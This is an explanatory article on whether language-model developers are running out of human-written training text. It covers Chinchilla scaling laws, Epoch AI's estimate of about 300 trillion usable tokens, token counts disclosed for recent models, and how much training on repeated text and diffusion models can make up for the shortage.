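# Data scarcity in AI: how much training data is left, and whether combining models could supply more

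## What is training data, and why could a shortage slow AI progress?

Training data is the material a machine-learning system learns from. For large language models, which power assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, this is mostly text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but the supply is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the usable public stock at hundreds of trillions of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Researchers disagree about how much this limits progress and what could ease the limit. Some proposals combine several models, either to learn more from the same text or to use data that no single developer can obtain.

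### How a language model learns from text

A token is a word or a piece of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability. A large training run does this for trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each step is the token that follows.

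The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. It is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Researchers average this over text the model has not seen. For *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models and found a tight correlation between loss and accuracy on a broad set of tests. A small reduction in loss raised accuracy more when the loss was already low.

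Training also takes compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations to process one token and about 4N more to work out how to adjust its parameters, so training on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations.

All of this is pre-training, which produces a model that continues text but is not yet an assistant that answers questions. To make it one, developers train it further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems where each attempt can be checked automatically, such as with a unit test or against a known answer. In *Back to the future*, a Stanford lecture, Hashimoto stresses that these later stages also depend on having the right data. But they use far less human text, and the worry about running out mainly concerns pre-training.

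### The scaling law and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since human text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

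The constants published in 2022 were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and traced their poor fit to rounding and to fitting software that had stopped too early. The study's estimates are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The uncertainty is wide, especially for B, so the losses below are illustrations rather than forecasts.

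| Parameters | Loss with 20 billion tokens | Loss with 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.530 | 2.328 |
| 10 billion | 2.333 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2.245 | 2.042 |
| 1 trillion | 2.205 | 2.003 |
| No limit | 2.173 | 1.970 |

Down each column, N grows while D stays fixed, so A/N^α shrinks towards zero but the data term, B/D^β, does not change. However large the model, its loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, which is 2.173 for 20 billion tokens. A model with only 10 billion parameters gets below 2.173 if it is trained on ten times as much text, or 200 billion tokens.

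This floor is open to question because it lies at the edge of what anyone has measured. *Skaling*, a Meta study by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), found that the 2022 formula errs by up to several percent when model size and data are badly out of balance, as they are for a developer short of text. Their replacement formula, which raises the sum of the two penalty terms to a fitted power k, fits better but still has a floor, E + (B/D^β)^k.

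Enlarging the model may not even bring a developer close to the floor. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The likely cause is overfitting, in which the larger model fitted the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. With much stronger regularization, here a pull on the weights towards zero, performance again improved steadily with size, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43. The height of the floor therefore depends partly on the training method.

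### How much text a given amount of compute calls for

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Since C = 6ND, a model 1% larger leaves about 1% fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the gain from the extra parameters exactly offsets the harm from the missing tokens, and differentiating the scaling law under this constraint puts that point at

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

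Substituting N = C/(6D) and solving for D shows that the compute-optimal amount of data is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to one half (0.49 with Epoch's constants). Compute-optimal data and model size therefore both grow roughly with the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues' results implied that models should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that was trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens. The ratio became known as the Chinchilla rule.

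With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N². Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens then takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A hundred times more compute is enough for 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, ten times as much of each, and in the table the loss falls from 2.530 to 2.131. If the text runs out at 20 billion tokens, the developer can still use the extra compute to train a model with 100 billion parameters, but the loss only falls to 2.245. More than a quarter of the improvement is lost, and the next hundredfold increase in compute would help much less, because the loss is already close to its floor.

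A shortage could slow AI progress because additional compute would still improve models, but by less and less. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. Under the square-root relation, the amount of text needed to match that growth in compute doubles every year.

The figure of 20 is less certain than the square root. Two checks support it. Epoch's refit gives about 20, whereas the faulty constants had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) showed that ambiguities of up to 15% in the reported model sizes barely change the figure. However, both checks reuse the 2022 training runs. Using newer runs, Videau and colleagues found that the optimal ratios given by the old formula and their own diverge by as much as a hundredfold at the largest compute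 budgets. The rule is now best treated as a historical result and a convenient reference point.

### Why developers exceed the rule

The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process each token, so a smaller model saves money when a product is popular. Developers therefore overtrain smaller models, which means training them on more text than is compute-optimal for their size.

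In the table, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens ends up with almost the same loss as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens (2.328 against 2.333), for the same training compute. The smaller model takes a tenth as much compute to run. Sardana and colleagues considered a more realistic case, in which a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead cuts total compute by 17%. They used the faulty 2022 constants, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the smaller model does save compute.

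The smallest model they tested, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 training tokens per parameter, although gains at such extreme ratios came more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict.

Developers now train models on far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio of data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models had reached 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

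Overtraining brings a shortage closer because it uses up text faster than following the rule would. But a developer who runs short of text can go back to training larger models on fewer tokens each, though these models cost more to run.

### Three meanings of "more data"

Some training methods get more out of each token than others, so a token count alone doesn't show how much data a developer effectively has. Effective data is the amount of fresh, unique text that would give the same loss as the data and method actually used. Kim and colleagues measure it by estimating how many tokens a standard training recipe would need to match a better one. Their best single model, trained on 200 million tokens with strong regularization, matched what the standard recipe would reach with 2.09 times as many, so its effective data was about 418 million tokens. Their standard recipe already passes over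 the text several times, and comparing against a single pass would give a different multiple.

"More data" can mean data that nobody has trained on before, such as private archives, company records or messages. Using it raises D, and one claim is that a million times more such data exists than AI systems use. "More data" can also mean learning more from each token, which raises effective data while D stays the same. A third meaning is generating new data, by having models write text or attempt problems that a program can check. Hashimoto's lecture separates "using data better" from making new data, but the two can overlap, because a model that trains on another model's rewording of a textbook gets new tokens but perhaps no new facts.

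### Four techniques and two kinds of combination

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Each model has to process every token, so running eight models of equal size takes eight times as much compute as running one.

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them position by position. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

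A mixture of experts is a model divided into sub-networks, only a few of which are active for each token. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another model or of an ensemble. It can transfer much of an ensemble's advantage to a single model that takes little compute to run.

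Ensembles and merging are easy to confuse because both involve averaging, but an ensemble averages models' predictions, while merging averages their weights. A toy model with two weights shows the difference. It multiplies its input by the first weight, then multiplies the result by the second. Model P has weights 2 and 3, and model Q has weights −2 and −3. Given the input 1, both output 6. Averaging their predictions also gives 6, but averaging their weights gives a model with weights 0 and 0, which outputs 0 for every input. Two networks can compute the same thing with incompatible weights, so merging works only when the weights happen to correspond or someone has aligned them.

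"Combining models" can also mean two different things depending on the data used. Several models may train on the same data, in the hope that each picks up something the others miss and together they learn more from each token. Or each model may train on a different owner's data, such as the records of eight hospitals that cannot share them, so that the combination draws on more data.

Success in combining models trained on the same text is weak evidence that combining models trained on separate owners' text will work. When all members of an ensemble train on the same text, each is already as good as that text and its training method allow, and the ensemble only has to improve on that. Separate owners' models start out worse because each is trained on only part of the text. Suppose eight owners hold 20 billion tokens each, all of similar text. By the scaling law with Epoch's constants, no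 model trained on one share gets below a loss of 2.173, while joint training, meaning one model trained on all 160 billion tokens, has a floor of 1.983. Any method of combining the eight separate models has to make up that difference to make full use of the data.

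## How much human-written text is left, and when would it run out?

When human-written text would run out depends on how much usable text exists and how fast the largest training runs grow. The best-known estimate of both comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who first published it in 2022 and revised it heavily in June 2024. They now estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text and expect the largest training runs to need all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

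### The size of the indexed web

Villalobos and colleagues started with the indexed web, the part that search engines list, and used Google's index as a stand-in for it. They estimated the index's size from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is crude. For the same word, Google's interface for programmers reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page, which doubles the estimate.

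The rest of the calculation uses Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training datasets derive. Its average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published estimate is 510 trillion tokens, from a simulation that drew each input from its plausible range. The 95% interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

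As a check, the researchers estimated how much people write. They used large platforms' user statistics to calculate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled this down for earlier years, when fewer people were online, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text behind logins, which search engines can't reach, so it serves as an upper bound on the indexed web.

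The web's growth rate has little effect on when text would run out. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as fast as new ones arrive, or because Google limits what it keeps. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year. If they had allowed 20% instead of 10%, the stock after ten years would be about 2.5 times larger, but growing demand would use up the difference in roughly one year. Common Crawl may also contain too much English, which makes up about 45% of its pages but only 20% of the web in another survey. Correcting for this would multiply the stock by at most 2.25, which growing demand would also use up in about a year.

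### How much of the text is usable

A lot of web text is junk that makes models worse, so developers filter it heavily. Villalobos and colleagues used other teams' experiments to correct their estimate for quality. In one, researchers used standard filters to cut Common Crawl to 20% of its size, then found that models did best when trained on only half of what remained. Another team discarded only about 30% when filtering, and its data still produced better models than collections assembled by hand. From results like these, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on.

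They then made an upward correction, because a developer can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI's summary of the study puts the benefit of repetition at a factor of 2 to 5. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range, 20% and 3.2, the whole calculation is

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

Epoch rounds its own result to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

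Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens in this figure are distinct text, and the rest come from counting the same text again when it is reused in training. Dataset sizes should be compared with the smaller number, because Epoch counts each data point in a dataset once, however often it is used in training, as Our World in Data (2026) explains. A dataset of 100 trillion distinct tokens would therefore contain all the usable text on the indexed web.

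### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways. The first assumes that past growth will continue. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest datasets would exceed 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade.

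The second projection starts from compute, since a developer has no use for text that it cannot afford to train on. Combining C = 6ND with the Chinchilla ratio, D = 20N, gives

D = √(20C/6)

The researchers applied this formula to a forecast of the largest training runs that accounted for limits on spending and the supply of computing power. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, after which the compute-based one grows more slowly. The final forecast gives them equal weight. The median date for the stock running out is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The largest run would then use about 5 × 10^28 operations and, according to the formula, about 400 trillion tokens.

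These estimates assume that developers follow the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and most don't. If they train on r tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(rC/6), so five times the Chinchilla ratio requires √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text for the same compute. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, text would run out about a year earlier. A hundred times the ratio requires ten times as much text, which would run out between two and three years earlier. These shifts match Epoch AI's dates of 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold.

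To estimate how far developers will overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues built a small economic model in which customers buy more tokens from an AI model when it is better or cheaper. Depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price, the most profitable ratio of training tokens to parameters ranged from roughly the Chinchilla ratio to a hundred times that. They considered fivefold overtraining reasonable for the largest models, because developers overtrain small models most. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, used about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio, far less than the 8-billion-parameter version. At the twentyfold ratio that Epoch later found among recent open-weight models, the same arithmetic would move the median date for running out of text from 2028 to about 2026.

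Villalobos and colleagues estimated that progress would continue for another three to six years after that date, at a falling rate, before levelling off. They estimated that training ever larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could improve them as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, but it would take between 100 and 1,000 times more compute. They also considered paying people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

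### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text much sooner, by 2024 according to Epoch AI, although Fortune (2024) reported the forecast as 2026. It defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web text and curated material, such as books and scientific papers, and estimated that only about 10 trillion tokens of it existed.

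Two findings from 2023 changed the estimate. The first was that carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections did. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. The second was that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5. These corrections raise it from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

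The first forecast failed because it underestimated supply, while demand grew about as fast as expected. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 version had estimated for the entire high-quality stock. The definition of usable text changed a lot in those two years and could change again, in either direction. As of May 2026, however, Villalobos and colleagues' web page for the estimate still showed the June 2024 figures. Sources still cite the same range of dates for when text would run out, and Data Stewards found it in the AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of AI.

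### A count by source

In a 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon, Mark Cummins instead estimated how many tokens there are in each place where people write or speak.

| Source | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| FineWeb, a filtered English dataset from Common Crawl | 15 |
| Comparable text in other languages in Common Crawl | 18 |
| All high-quality web text | 60–160 |
| Every book ever published | 21 |
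| Academic articles | 1 |
| Public code | 0.8 |
| Private code | 20 |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 |
| Facebook posts | 140 |
| Speech in YouTube videos | 7 |
| Stored instant messages | 650 |
| Stored email | 1,200 |

Cummins calculated most entries by multiplying a few numbers. For books, he multiplied about 180 million titles by 90,000 words each. For email, he started with 350 billion messages a day, removed 85% as spam and three quarters of the remainder as copies sent to several recipients, and assumed 50 words for each message left. These estimates are only accurate to an order of magnitude, which is all he intended.

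Cummins put the upper limit for public text at 100 to 200 trillion tokens in all languages, and 40 to 90 trillion in English. His range for high-quality web text, 60 to 160 trillion tokens, includes the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens in Epoch's calculation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts extrapolate from Common Crawl, and Cummins described his reasoning about the rest of the web as extremely crude.

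Duplicates are a problem for both. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would shrink to 3 or 4 trillion if its makers removed every copy, but they chose not to because models trained on the fully deduplicated version performed worse. Some of those copies are presumably the same page collected in different years, which Epoch avoids by counting each page once. But a press release on fifty websites still counts fifty times in Epoch's raw total of 510 trillion. Epoch then takes 10% to 40% of this total, although that range is a share of deduplicated text, so the amount of distinct text may be lower than 100 trillion tokens. On the other hand, Common Crawl leaves out PDFs and many dynamically loaded pages, some of which contain good text.

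Private text is far more plentiful than public text. Cummins estimated that Gmail alone holds about 400 trillion tokens, but he considered private messages clearly off limits to responsible companies. Villalobos and colleagues gave similar reasons for leaving them out, and added that competing platforms hold the data in separate pieces. Even if one developer could use all of it, they calculated, adding the closed platforms and messaging apps to the web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. (A later section takes up the total amount of private data.)

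They think images and video would not delay the shortage by much either. They counted each image, and each second of video, as 30 tokens of text, which gave 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The video figure may be too low. They assumed that people have uploaded a trillion seconds of video a year to YouTube for ten years, which comes to 300 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion they state. Correcting this would triple the total for all video. Still, most of what a language model can learn from a video may come from the speech, and people speak at no more than about five tokens a second.

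### What developers have disclosed since 2024

Some developers publish how many tokens they trained on, so the forecast can be partly checked against actual training runs. The largest text dataset disclosed in 2025 was Alibaba's for Qwen3, with 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to a tracker of training runs by Tramel. A list of datasets by Lockwood gives the same figure for Qwen3-Max. In 2026, DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. Two models have higher counts. The model page for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5* gives about 48 trillion, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives 45 trillion for Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab's first open-weight model. But both models also learn from images, audio and video, and neither figure separates out the text.

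| Model | Year | Tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | Tramel |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | Tramel |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 23 | Tramel |
| Trinity Large | 2025 | 17 | Tramel |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | 6 | Tramel |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | The Decoder |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 27 | Xiaomi |
| MiMo-V2.5 (with images, video and audio) | 2026 | 48 | Xiaomi |
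| Inkling (with images, video and audio) | 2026 | 45 | Hugging Face |

The largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold in the 13 months between Llama 3 (April 2024) and Qwen3 (May 2025), almost exactly the historical rate. Growth then slowed sharply. Inkling, released 14 months after Qwen3, used only 25% more tokens, and some of those were not text. If the earlier growth had continued, the largest disclosed dataset would have reached about 90 trillion tokens or more by the summer of 2026.

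One possible explanation is that good text is already getting scarce. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a model with a trillion parameters, mentions that high-quality human data is increasingly limited. A developer facing a shortage would become more selective and look for other ways to improve its models before it had used every token, so token counts would probably level off well below the total stock.

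But the list is a poor sample of the largest training runs. It omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the developers it includes may be short of compute rather than text. Villalobos and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 and had to infer from compute that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra used roughly 13 trillion tokens each. The same method gives a rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, whose training run is the largest Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the Chinchilla ratio, that much compute calls for 41 trillion tokens, close to the largest disclosed counts. At ten times the ratio, it calls for about 130 trillion, more than all the distinct text in Epoch's estimate. Both numbers are too high if a large part of the compute went into later training stages.

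Developers reveal even less about where the tokens come from. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists public data, data from third parties, and data that models generated or altered, without giving the share of each. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the accompanying documentation had "almost nothing of interest in it". Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of Inkling's 45 trillion training tokens came from people, or whether the total includes repeats. DeepSeek describes its pre-training data only as public and licensed.

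The later training stages can keep improving a model at mathematics or programming while its pre-training dataset stays the same size, so steady gains in capability would not show that text is still plentiful.

### A worked example of the crossing date

Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, somewhat faster than the fourfold figure that Kim and colleagues cite. Under the square-root relation, compute-optimal data then grows by √5, or about 2.2 times a year. A dataset that starts at D₀ tokens then reaches a stock of S tokens after

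ln(S/D₀) / ln(√5) years

A stock of 300 trillion tokens is 8.3 times the size of Qwen3's 36 trillion-token dataset from May 2025. Datasets would take 2.6 years to grow that much, reaching the size of the stock around the start of 2028, in line with Epoch's median. The table repeats the calculation for Inkling and for both ends of Epoch's 90% interval. The column for 100 trillion also shows when a single dataset would contain all the distinct text, if no text is repeated.

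| Starting point | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: 36 trillion, May 2025 | August 2026 | start of 2028 | mid-2029 |
| Inkling: 45 trillion, July 2026 | mid-2027 | late 2028 | spring 2030 |

A tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by less than three years, so a better count of web pages would do little to pin it down, and even a large addition such as private messages would delay it only slightly. Varying the growth rate of compute within the range Epoch considers plausible doesn't move the date much either. Starting from Qwen3, the crossing would come in mid-2028 if compute grew fourfold a year, or in autumn 2027 if it grew sixfold.

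A change in the growth trend could move the run-out date a lot. Between Qwen3 and Inkling, the largest disclosed dataset grew by only about 20% a year. If that continued, datasets would not reach 300 trillion tokens until about 2036. Epoch's most aggressive scenario, in which hundredfold overtraining exhausts the stock in 2025, already looks wrong for the developers that publish their numbers, since none of their datasets reached even an eighth of 300 trillion tokens that year.

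### Text that exists but that developers may not use

Epoch's stock includes any public text in the index, whether or not its owner allows training on it. Website owners can refuse crawlers, the programs that collect pages, in a robots.txt file or in their terms of use. They can also block crawlers outright or sue. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) lists lawsuits brought by the New York Times, the Authors Guild, Concord Music Group and Alden Newspapers over training. It also notes that its authors know of no payment to the people who wrote the web text that models learn from.

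Some developers now obtain part of their data by agreement. DeepSeek lists licensed data alongside public data, and Thinking Machines Lab lists data acquired from third parties, but the prices and amounts aren't public. Cost can also restrict access to legally available data. Anyone may download US federal court documents, but the official system charges 10 cents a page, and Cummins estimated on Educating Silicon that the full collection would cost around $1 billion.

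By the formula above, the crossing would come about ten months earlier if owners withdrew half of all usable text, and almost three years earlier if they withdrew 90%. But text varies in value, and newspapers and authors own much of the carefully edited text that is scarce on the web. Restrictions also hurt new developers more than established ones, which may have collected the text before its owners objected.

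### Has the text already run out?

Some prominent people in AI have said that training data has already run out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data" in December 2024. In January 2025, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said, "We've exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge … in AI training," and that this had happened in 2024. His remark has since recirculated as if it were new, and TRT World's account of it is undated, so readers could mistake which year he meant. TRT World also quotes Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, who connected Musk's claim with a study suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. Duncan may have meant Epoch's study, in which 2026 is the earliest year in the projected range and the median is 2028.

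Musk's claim, taken literally, does not fit the counts. The largest disclosed dataset at the end of 2025, Qwen3's, had 36 trillion tokens, about a third of the distinct usable text in Epoch's estimate. The claim is more plausible for curated text. Cummins counts 4.8 trillion tokens in the books Google has scanned, and adding all academic articles, patents and public code brings the total to about 7 trillion, a fifth of the size of Qwen3's dataset. A developer with access to all of this material could have used it up by 2024. After that, it could have expanded its dataset only with ordinary web pages, a growing number of which are machine-written. DeepSeek already filters out pages that look automatically generated, according to The Decoder.

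The contrary view is that data will not limit pre-training until after 2026. On this view, AI companies saw the limit coming years in advance and have almost certainly prepared more data-efficient methods, including more passes over the same text. The disclosed datasets are consistent with that timing, but the companies have not published their preparations. A developer that kept increasing its training data 2.2-fold each year would need more than 100 trillion tokens by 2026 or 2027. After that, the forecast depends on how much a model gains from training on the same text again.

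## How much does a model gain from reading the same text again?

Training a model four times on the same text works almost as well as training it once on four times as much text. Each further pass, or epoch, adds less, and too many can make the model worse. Researchers disagree about how much repetition can make up for a shortage of new text, which depends on the size of the model, the kind of text and the training method.

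### Why a second pass teaches less than the first

When a model first trains on a sentence, many of its errors come from gaps in what it has learned about language or the world. Correcting these errors also improves its predictions for other text. By the second pass, the model predicts the sentence better, so there is less to correct. Some of the remaining error comes from details that nobody could guess, such as a phone number. The model can reduce that error only by memorizing the details, which doesn't help it predict other text.

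After many passes, memorization can turn into overfitting, where the loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on held-out text, which is set aside for testing. A rising held-out loss doesn't always mean a less capable model. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its held-out loss rose, but on multiple-choice questions it favoured the right answers over the wrong ones by a growing margin. The model probably became overconfident, which the loss penalizes heavily. Studies that measure only loss may therefore overstate the harm from repetition.

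### A formula for the value of repeated text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters once on 178 billion tokens, and the same kind of model four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, performance did not drop significantly until models made more than about four passes over the same data.

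To predict the effect of more passes, the researchers assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

D' = U + U R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

D' is the effective data, U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave R\* = 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. D' is close to the total number of tokens processed when there are few repeats, but levels off at U(1 + R\*), about 16.4 times the unique text, as repeats increase.

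For a dataset of 10 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives the following values, in trillions of tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 160 | 106 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 400 | 152 | 0.8 |
| No limit | – | 164 | 0 |

Epoch AI estimates that there are roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens. Sixteen passes over them would give about 1,060 trillion effective tokens, compared with the 300 trillion that Epoch counts after its own allowance for repetition. If demand grows 2.2-fold a year, the difference would delay the shortage by about another year and a half. Training would also take 50% more compute than training on 1,060 trillion tokens of fresh text.

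### When repetition starts to hurt

The 2023 formula can't represent overfitting, because the effective data it calculates never shrinks as passes increase. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which the loss had clearly risen, reasoning that a developer could stop training earlier. The formula is therefore least reliable for large numbers of passes. In the journal version of the study, Muennighoff and colleagues label repetition worthless at 40 passes, although the formula still gives the 40th pass 8% of the value of fresh text.

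The newest measurements are less favourable. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. By the 2023 formula, it would take about 25. In about a quarter of the runs that allowed the comparison, the model trained on repeated text did worse than one trained on the same text once.

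They found that the cost of repetition depends mainly on one quantity:

z = RN/U

N is the number of parameters, so z increases with repeats and with parameters per unique token. The loss is about 0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte higher than that of a model trained on fresh text. Assuming four bytes per token, that is roughly 0.056 z^1.07 nats per token, the unit used so far.

This explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, one with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion after about four. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes over web text stayed at about four. For code, which is more predictable, it was about three. Repeating each portion of text many times in a row worked far worse than returning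 to it once per pass.

A developer with a better training method may gain more from repeated text than these results suggest. The models in the main experiment had at most 361 million parameters, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) or other regularization to limit overfitting. The stronger regularization that Kim and colleagues tested, covered in the next section, should allow more passes.

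### Models that fill in masked text

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it makes the same predictions every time it rereads a text. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in masked text. Each time a passage comes up in training, the software hides a random share of its tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, so the model rarely gets the same prediction task twice.

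In 2025, two teams found that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They used the 2023 formula to estimate R\* at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. The figure for ordinary models is twice the original estimate, so R\* varies with the experiment.

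Ni and colleagues found a similar crossover with larger datasets. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. Ordinary models still did better when text was plentiful. Diffusion models also overfitted eventually, but much later than ordinary models.

Diffusion models need far more compute to get these gains. Earlier studies that trained on the data only once found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much training compute to match an ordinary model. Ni and colleagues estimate from preliminary experiments that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much to reach its full potential, which is usually well above an ordinary model's. Generating text one step per token also takes 16 to 4,700 times as many operations, depending on the length, although hardware can do much of this work in parallel.

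According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, the compute at which diffusion models catch up grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of unique text. If their fit held at 10 trillion tokens, diffusion models would catch up at about 3.5 × 10^30 operations, roughly 7,000 times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. This estimate is very uncertain because the dataset would be 100,000 times larger than any they used for the fit. Still, the fit suggests that diffusion models will help sooner in fields with little data than in general pre-training.

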